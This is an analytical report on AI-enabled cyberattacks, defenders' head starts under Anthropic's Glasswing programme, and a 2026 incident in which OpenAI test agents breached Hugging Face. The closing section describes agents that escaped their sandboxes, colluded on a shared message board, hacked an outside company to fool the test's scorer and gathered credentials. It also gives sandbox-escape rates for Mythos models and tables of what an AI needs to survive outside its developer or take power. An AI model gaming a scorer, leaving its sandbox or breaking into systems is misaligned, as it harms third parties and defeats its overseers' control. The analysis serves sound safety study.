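The evidence against China is partly private too. Klein cited similarities with earlier Chinese operations and targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours and took weekends off. China's embassy in the United States denied involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have used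 a private one, and suggested the hackers wanted to be noticed.

Klein qualified the claim of autonomy by noting that people built the software that coordinated Claude's work, which he called the hardest part of the system. He thought that without the system, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. The 80% to 90% figure leaves out the work of building the software, so it overstates how much of the whole campaign Claude could have done alone.

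These doubts mostly concern how much Claude added, and bear less on how quickly attackers adopted it. Klein said that in March 2025, hackers were copying and pasting text from chatbots to write malicious software or deceptive emails. Six months later, at least one group was using an AI agent to attack many targets at once.

### Why an attacker can start sooner

GTG-1002 had to integrate AI into its work, as a law firm or hospital does, but it could build its system once and reuse it against each new target. It relied mostly on free, publicly available security tools, and nobody had to approve a purchase or train a large workforce. When Claude reported a password that didn't work, the hackers lost only a little time. They could fail against most targets and still get valuable data.

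A hospital that wants AI to find weaknesses in its network first needs money and a supplier. It then has to test whether the tool could interrupt medical equipment, decide what data the tool may see, and train people to use and maintain it. Even then, the tool only lists weaknesses. Staff still have to repair every affected system, and they may have to wait until a ward can do without a machine. A mistaken repair could stop the machine from working, which gives the hospital a good reason for caution that the attacker doesn't have.

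The hospital also has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose it has 16 dangerous flaws and a 90% chance of repairing each one in time. If the chances are independent, it has only a 19% chance of repairing all 16 in time (0.9¹⁶). To have a 90% chance of repairing them all, it would need a success rate of more than 99% on each. Each unrepaired flaw gives the attacker another opportunity, although other defences may still prevent a break-in.

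### How quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them

Google's threat researchers measure the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw it repairs. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released.

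VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a much longer time, a median of 80 days between the publication of a flaw and known exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The company tracks flaws that attackers have exploited. The two measures cover different flaws and start from different events. A few very early attacks can also pull a mean below zero. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 10 and 29 days after their patches, the mean is −7 days but the median is 10.

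Defenders have become slower to patch flaws. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. The organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

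One reason may be that the median organisation had 16 flaws from the catalogue to patch, up from 11. Organisations may have patched about as many flaws as before, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, though multiplying a median by an overall share gives only a rough estimate. If organisations are limited by how many flaws they can patch, an AI tool that finds more will lengthen the list without making them much safer.

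AI probably explains little of this deterioration. Verizon's data end in October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, does not regard the breaches of 2025 as the direct result of AI. Criminals have found other ways to work faster. Some groups break into a network and hand it over to another group, and the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial break-in.

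Public bodies can be particularly slow to fix security flaws. The security company Tenable found that government organisations took 116 days on average to repair one flaw that spies had exploited, although US federal civilian agencies had a deadline of seven days. Claude Code had been on general release for about 116 days when Anthropic caught GTG-1002. Tenable's figure covers only one flaw, and other government bodies did not have the same deadline, but it shows that setting a deadline may not be enough to get flaws fixed quickly.

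In June 2026, CISA issued a stricter order that requires federal civilian agencies to patch some flaws within three days. The deadline depends on four criteria, including whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. Security Boulevard's *CISA to Require Federal Agencies to Patch Some Vulnerabilities Within 3 Days* (2026) cites the rise of AI as part of the reason for the order. CISA (2026) lets agencies postpone fixing less risky flaws, which is sensible if they can fix only a few.

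The new deadline also has limits. Agencies had 180 days to adopt it, until 7 December 2026, and the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, according to the legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. It therefore can't stop attacks on those flaws, which pull Google's average below zero. The deadline also binds only federal agencies, as CyberScoop points out, so a local hospital or school district can ignore it.

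### How quickly AI hacking ability improves and spreads

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

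AISI limits how much text each model can process per task, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. On the other hand, only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and its simulated company networks have no active defenders. The results are good evidence that the models are improving quickly, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against a well-defended bank.

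GTG-1002 used a model that Anthropic hosted, so the company could see the activity and ban the accounts. Anthropic couldn't have done either if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

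The lower figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The higher one comes from long simulated attacks, on which it matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. A full simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

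The lag may be longer for the newest capabilities. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

But the lag will probably not last indefinitely, even if the leading developers never publish their weights, because better chips and methods make it cheaper for others to train an equally capable model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz urge governments to prepare during the "critical period" before poorer groups can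 reproduce a capability.

### A timeline of exposure

Suppose a developer's model gains a new hacking capability in month 0, and attackers get an equivalent one in month 6. The median institution first gets access to a defensive tool in month 6 too. It needs 12 months to buy the tool, test it and repair its systems, so it finishes in month 18. Let *A* be the month when attackers can use the capability and *D* the month when the institution has its defence in place. The institution is exposed for

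*E* = *D* − *A*

months, or not at all if *D* comes first. Here *E* is 12 months.

| Attackers get the capability | Defence ready in month 12 | Defence ready in month 18 | Defence ready in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 8 months exposed | 14 months exposed | 20 months exposed |
| Month 6 | 6 months exposed | 12 months exposed | 18 months exposed |
| Month 10 | 2 months exposed | 8 months exposed | 14 months exposed |

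Delaying attackers by a month reduces the institution's exposure as much as the institution adopting a month sooner. If a later release delays both by six months, the institution is still exposed for 12 months, starting six months later. Such a delay shortens the exposure only if defenders can use it to do something attackers can't.

One way to arrange this is to give defenders a head start by giving them access to the capability before it is widely available to attackers. If the institution had access from month 0, it would be ready in month 12 and exposed for six months. Even this head start, the longest possible in this example, removes only half of the exposure. The institution would have to adopt the tool twice as fast to remove the rest.

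The median also doesn't show how long the slowest institutions take. If 1,000 institutions finish at an even rate between months 6 and 30, the median is still month 18, but 500 are exposed at that point. Six months later, 250 remain exposed, and attackers can look for them.

Meanwhile, attackers' tools keep improving. Over the 12 months of exposure, the length of the tasks they can automate would grow almost threefold if it doubled every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. A defence the institution chose in month 6 may therefore be out of date by month 18, in which case the institution would still be exposed.

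### The advantages of owning the system

A software company can do much of the work of defending its customers, but this timeline assumes that each institution defends itself alone. The company has the source code and can search for flaws before it releases a product. When it finds one later, a single patch can protect every customer who installs it. If the company hosts the software, it can install the patch for them.

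Suppose suppliers maintain the software of 60% of the institutions and finish the repairs by month 8. Those institutions are exposed for two months and the others for 12, so average exposure falls from 12 months to six without any hospital adopting AI. The automated bug-finding tools that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent worked partly this way.

Developers' best models could also stay ahead of the ones that attackers use. Heim and Pilz suggest using advanced models to find vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with less capable models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, that lag helps defenders as long as someone fixes the vulnerabilities.

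Early results are fairly encouraging. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. VulnCheck found that 126 of these had led to entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and confirmed that attackers had exploited only one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity concluded that leading AI models were for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Across all exploited flaws, the share that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

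However, exploitation often takes months to discover, so the count of one confirmed case out of 126 may rise. Attackers may also have found the thousands of unpublished findings harder to exploit. Publishing a patch reveals that a flaw exists and can help attackers work out what it is. A patch makes customers safer if they install it quickly, but those who take 43 days may be in more danger than before. Shared repairs therefore mainly benefit institutions whose suppliers install them, and do much less for a hospital whose own staff have to patch old equipment.

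### Biology

In biology, attackers also have to do physical work. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Carrying out such a plan is harder. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks representing the main stages of such work. About 5% of those with AI and about 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group succeeded that it could have missed a modest benefit.

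Physical work slows defenders too. A company can send a software patch to all its customers, but a vaccine has to go through trials, and factories then have to make enough doses. AI may also help attackers more than defenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model.

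People can therefore be exposed for a long time even when attackers are slow. If attackers needed 36 months to use a biological capability and defenders needed 60 months to prepare, people would be exposed for 24 months, twice as long as the median institution was in the cyber example. Narayanan preferred screening DNA orders and checking buyers' identities, which could shorten the exposure by delaying attackers. Suppliers can also introduce these checks before anyone has the capability.

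## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. These organisations found flaws much faster than people could fix them, and few of the institutions that are slowest to defend themselves had direct access.

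### From internal use to public models

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse (Anthropic, 2026). It announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

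| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, on open-source software |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| By 12 June | Vetted organisations (Mythos 5) and the public (Fable 5, which blocks risky cyber tasks), until a US government order interrupted access to both |
| 21 August | Business customers, who could scan their own code with Mythos 5 but not use it directly |
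| 6 October | Security teams that apply for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Vetted organisations (Mythos 5.2) and the public (Fable 5.2) |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic could therefore release most of the model's abilities to the public while restricting the ones it feared most. The newest version costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did.

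### What Mythos could do

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. This is strong evidence that the model can plan and carry out a long attack, though not that it could get past active defenders.

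While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Some of the difference could come from changes in the browser or in how hard Mozilla looked.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with public models, so keeping Mythos from them gave defenders less of an advantage than Anthropic claimed.

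A later result gives both sides some support. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Each of the remaining bugs had therefore been found by at least one other model. But finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview's advantage was greatest in building attacks and finding the most sophisticated flaws.

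Most of the reported flaws were real. By November, outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings from its open-source scans and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data, and only one was a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

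### Delaying attackers without delaying defenders

Selective acceleration means withholding a model from the public while speeding up its use for defence, so that the delay falls on attackers. As in the earlier timeline of exposure, let *A* be the month when attackers get a comparable model. Let *G* be the month when an institution gets access or someone starts defending it with the model, and *r* the number of months needed to find its flaws, repair them and install the repairs. The institution is ready in time only if

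*A* − *G* > *r*.

The left side is the head start, which is shorter for institutions that get access later. Attackers can use whichever comparable model they get first, so one careless developer can end the head start for every institution. *A* is therefore the earliest of several dates, including the developer's own unrestricted release, a rival's release, an open-weight release and the theft of a model.

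Nick Bostrom proposed the broader principle of differential technological development in 2002. He argued that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He added that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished between technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it, so that funders and governments could decide which to support. Glasswing fits this scheme awkwardly because attackers and defenders want the same model, so Anthropic had to favour certain users rather than certain technologies.

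Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He preferred decentralised defences, which people can use without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. Glasswing doesn't meet this standard, though open-source security software does.

Holden Karnofsky, who later worked on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, applied a similar idea to AI developers in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He described "defensive deployment", in which a careful developer waits until its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploys it urgently to reduce the danger from less careful developers.

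In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on a capability to become less practical as more developers learn to build it, so society also has to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. For a hospital, that means having backups and a way to treat patients when the computers are down. Glasswing can reduce the number of successful attacks, but it can't replace these preparations.

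### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. If its forecast was right, how much of a head start an institution gets depends heavily on when it gained access.

| First access | If attackers get a comparable model in early December 2026 | If they get one in early June 2027 |
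|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 2 June 2026 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 October 2026 | 2 months | 8 months |

Open-weight models could shorten these times. If they stayed four to seven months behind, as in AISI's tests, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. However, AISI warned against applying that lag to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI caught up with at least some of Anthropic's cyber abilities sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of planning and carrying out cyber operations, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The companies ran the test on different tasks, so the similar scores of GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.1 are only rough evidence that the two models were equally capable.

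Defenders can keep their head start after a rival catches up if the rival also restricts access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out in September, refuses advanced cyber requests in its public version, and OpenAI planned to give defenders less restricted access through a programme called Daybreak. Both companies separate cyber abilities from the rest of the model. But Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public in any form, while OpenAI planned to give ordinary subscribers a restricted Astra within days of the first organisations getting access. OpenAI's approach gives the public most of the benefits sooner, but it relies from the start on safeguards that attackers will try to get around.

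### How long repairs take

Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. If users then took 43 days to install the patch, the median in Verizon's study, the whole repair would take about two months, which is shorter than most of the head starts in the table above. But maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws at the time of the report, so the average is weak evidence of how long the rest will take.

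The open-source results show how large the backlog has become. The table compares figures from May and November. The May figures come from Anthropic and Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list, and the November figures come from an update to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
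| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number patched by 532, so reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still waiting in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

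This estimate is rough because maintainers will decide not to fix some of the flaws, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Anthropic also removed many duplicates from the November total, so the two counts of reported flaws aren't fully comparable. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched when Anthropic's detailed public record marked only 202 as fixed.

A longer head start would help only if maintainers could use it. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review limits the number it can report. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the fund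 pays in Claude credits. These can pay for AI to draft patches and check reports, but not directly for a maintainer to spend more hours deciding whether a patch is safe.

Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that used a publicly available model.

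Glasswing's partners have a large backlog too. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, or about 7 for every 100 flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share of flaws repaired may be higher. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. If so, the backlog is probably much larger too.

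An unpatched flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, and attackers may never find many of these flaws. But the repair time *r* has to include the wait before anyone starts on a fix, and for many open-source projects that wait is probably longer than the defenders' head start.

### Reaching weaker institutions

In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing's original 50, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had directly reached about 0.1% of that group.

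It can protect many more indirectly, through partners that repair software other organisations use. For most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group also included organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors that were hardly represented in the first group.

Anthropic requires participants to prove their security is adequate before it gives them access. This protects the model from thieves, but it also excludes institutions with poor security, which may need the most help. Anthropic's newer products partly avoid this problem. A hospital can use a supplier's security tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a patch or an alert, so the hospital never controls the model. The hospital still has to buy the tool and install the patches.

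The October programme made direct access easier to apply for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers and a test of Opus 5.5 under the safeguards for each level of access except the highest. The test included ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each.

| Access | Who can get it | Permitted work | Attempts completed, out of 50 |
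|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own code | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, some individual researchers | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software | 4 |
| Red Team | Approved organisations | Simulated attacks on systems they are authorised to test | 34 |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Not given |

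Anthropic aims to answer applications for the Defense tier within a few days, and small security firms and open-source maintainers may qualify. On Anthropic's faster forecast, a small institution that gained access in October could still have had only two months before attackers caught up. That would have left it little time to choose a tool, let alone repair everything the tool found.

### Tools that also help attackers

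The safeguards made a large difference in the tests, where the same model completed no attempts for ordinary users and 34 for approved attack testers. The separation between tiers is imperfect, because four attempts succeeded in the Defense tier, which isn't meant for simulated attacks. A dishonest employee of an approved organisation, or a hacker who broke into one, might be able to misuse its access. Anthropic keeps data to monitor for this, and blocks ransomware and other especially dangerous actions even in the Red Team tier.

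The reports of flaws are valuable to attackers too. Anthropic knows of thousands of unpatched flaws in software that other people rely on. For each flaw it hasn't disclosed, it publishes only a hash, a code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't been changed. But anyone who stole the unpublished details could use them to attack the software.

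Defenders who get a model early get it before its developer has fixed all its faults. In a later test with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment for running software), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the percentages probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary work. Even so, a hospital that waited for the later model would have had a safer tool, but would have gone seven months without one.

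### Who decides who gets protected

Glasswing gave Anthropic considerable power over which organisations could defend themselves with its best model. Several launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large projects of this kind, but in October it was still running the programme itself and reviewing applicants for the highest tier with the US government.

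The US government can also stop access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, but it came ten days after Anthropic announced new partners in more than 15 countries. When Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, it began with US organisations. A foreign hospital or power company can't safely plan its defence around access that another country's government may withdraw.

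Buterin's decentralised approach would avoid this dependence, but attackers would get an open-weight Mythos on the same day as defenders. Anthropic could instead let several independent organisations, in different countries, approve applicants under published rules. This would spread the power more widely and keep the defenders' head start, but each additional organisation would be another place where an attacker might get access.

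### A bigger jump later

Withholding a model's cyber abilities may build up an overhang, whose effects a rival could unleash by releasing a similar model without safeguards. Repairing flaws reduces the damage such a release could do, but each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed. Mozilla had used successive Claude models all year to make Firefox safer, and each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding flaws in Firefox.

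Suppose an older model can find 1,000 flaws in a program, and a newer one can find those and 1,000 more. If defenders have repaired only 900 flaws, all among the first 1,000, an attacker could find 100 unrepaired flaws with the older model or 1,100 with the newer one. A developer could limit what attackers can find by giving only defenders the newer model, and loosening restrictions on the older one once defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can find. The developer would have to repeat this with each generation, and the plan would fail if a rival or thief released the newer model.

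Restricting only the dangerous uses also makes the jump smaller than withholding the whole model would. The public has been able to use Fable for other work, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 without weakening protection. So more institutions can practise defensive work with a public model, although they can't practise against everything an unrestricted model could do.

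### Defence outside cybersecurity

Anthropic has begun to use selective access in biology. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, but vetted life scientists can apply to use Mythos. Designing proteins that bind to a chosen target can be a step towards a drug or diagnostic test. In a test of this task, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Early access might help researchers find a treatment sooner, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take up much of the time needed to get it to patients.

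Governments can start detecting new pathogens without waiting for more capable AI. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing volunteers arriving at American airports in 2021 and later added wastewater from aircraft. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research project, sequences genetic material in wastewater, which could reveal a pathogen that nobody had thought to test for. These systems can warn of natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and they do little to help an attacker. But they detect a pathogen only after it has begun to spread, so they save lives only if a government acts on the warning.

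AI could also help people make better decisions about AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up work on tools for forecasting, negotiation and checking whether parties keep their agreements. Some simpler coordination tools are already widely used. Community Notes, one of Buterin's examples, adds a correction to a post on the social network X only if users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful. More powerful negotiation tools would be harder to restrict to good purposes, since one that helped governments agree on a treaty could also help companies fix prices.

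## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: whether limited integration constrains a misaligned AI

The hackers who misused Claude Code already had money, computers and colleagues, while a misaligned AI acting alone might start with none of these. Some people therefore argue that an AI with few roles in the economy can't do lasting harm, because it lacks money, computing power, authority and physical means. The best test of this claim so far came in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, without being told to attack it. The agents didn't need an economic role to break in, but they didn't gain lasting control.

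### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, a model gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available with more safeguards.

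Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. Like OpenAI's long-running model, they rarely gave up. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded agents for cheating during training, including by breaking into parts of a system to get an answer.

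The agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July, one of them used it to leave a request for help, other agents replied, and the service became a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted about 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others and persuaded agents near the end of their runs to risk failing their own tasks for the sake of the group.

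On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, although some wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one server, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. They copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets.

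### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Early reports such as Fortune (2026) had described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

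The agents carried out the attack to get around a check that they wrongly believed the scorer made. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got the flag, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

This explanation is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes, often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and had taken part in the attack. OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information. The conclusion about the motive is still fairly convincing because the agents discussed the scorer so often. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for answers, but it also describes the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

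Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. A misaligned AI could seek power this way without wanting it for its own sake, because access helps with many goals.

### Six weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

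| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Monitoring flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the package service, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
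| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 19–20 July | Monitoring flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents with the breach |
| 25 July | OpenAI was still investigating | It stopped all training and use of the research model |

The attack was mostly over before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

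OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the attack. The model was not public then, but that did not protect Hugging Face because the people who saw the signs did not stop the tests. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

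### What a misaligned AI would need

An AI needs much less to carry out a single breach than to survive outside its developer, and less to survive there than to take power. The table lists the main requirements at each stage and compares them with what the agents had in July.

| What the AI needs | For what | Does it depend on economic integration? | Did the agents have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill and time to use it | A single breach | No, the developer provides both | Yes |
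| Internet access and credentials | A single breach | Hardly, since people leave credentials exposed | Yes |
| A copy of its own weights | Surviving outside the developer | No, it depends on the developer's security | OpenAI reported no theft |
| Computers to run on | Surviving outside the developer | Partly, since it could steal or rent them | They used some outside servers, but ran on OpenAI's |
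| Money or human helpers | Surviving outside the developer | Partly, since it could use fraud or persuasion | None reported |
| Authority over companies, governments or armed forces | Taking power | Mostly | No |
| Control of factories, energy and chip supplies | Taking power | Mostly | No |

An AI could also do permanent damage without taking power, for example by helping somebody release a dangerous pathogen. This would require materials and a person or machine to handle them, but the AI wouldn't need to be deployed in banks or ministries. Limited integration therefore protects more against an AI takeover than against some other catastrophes.

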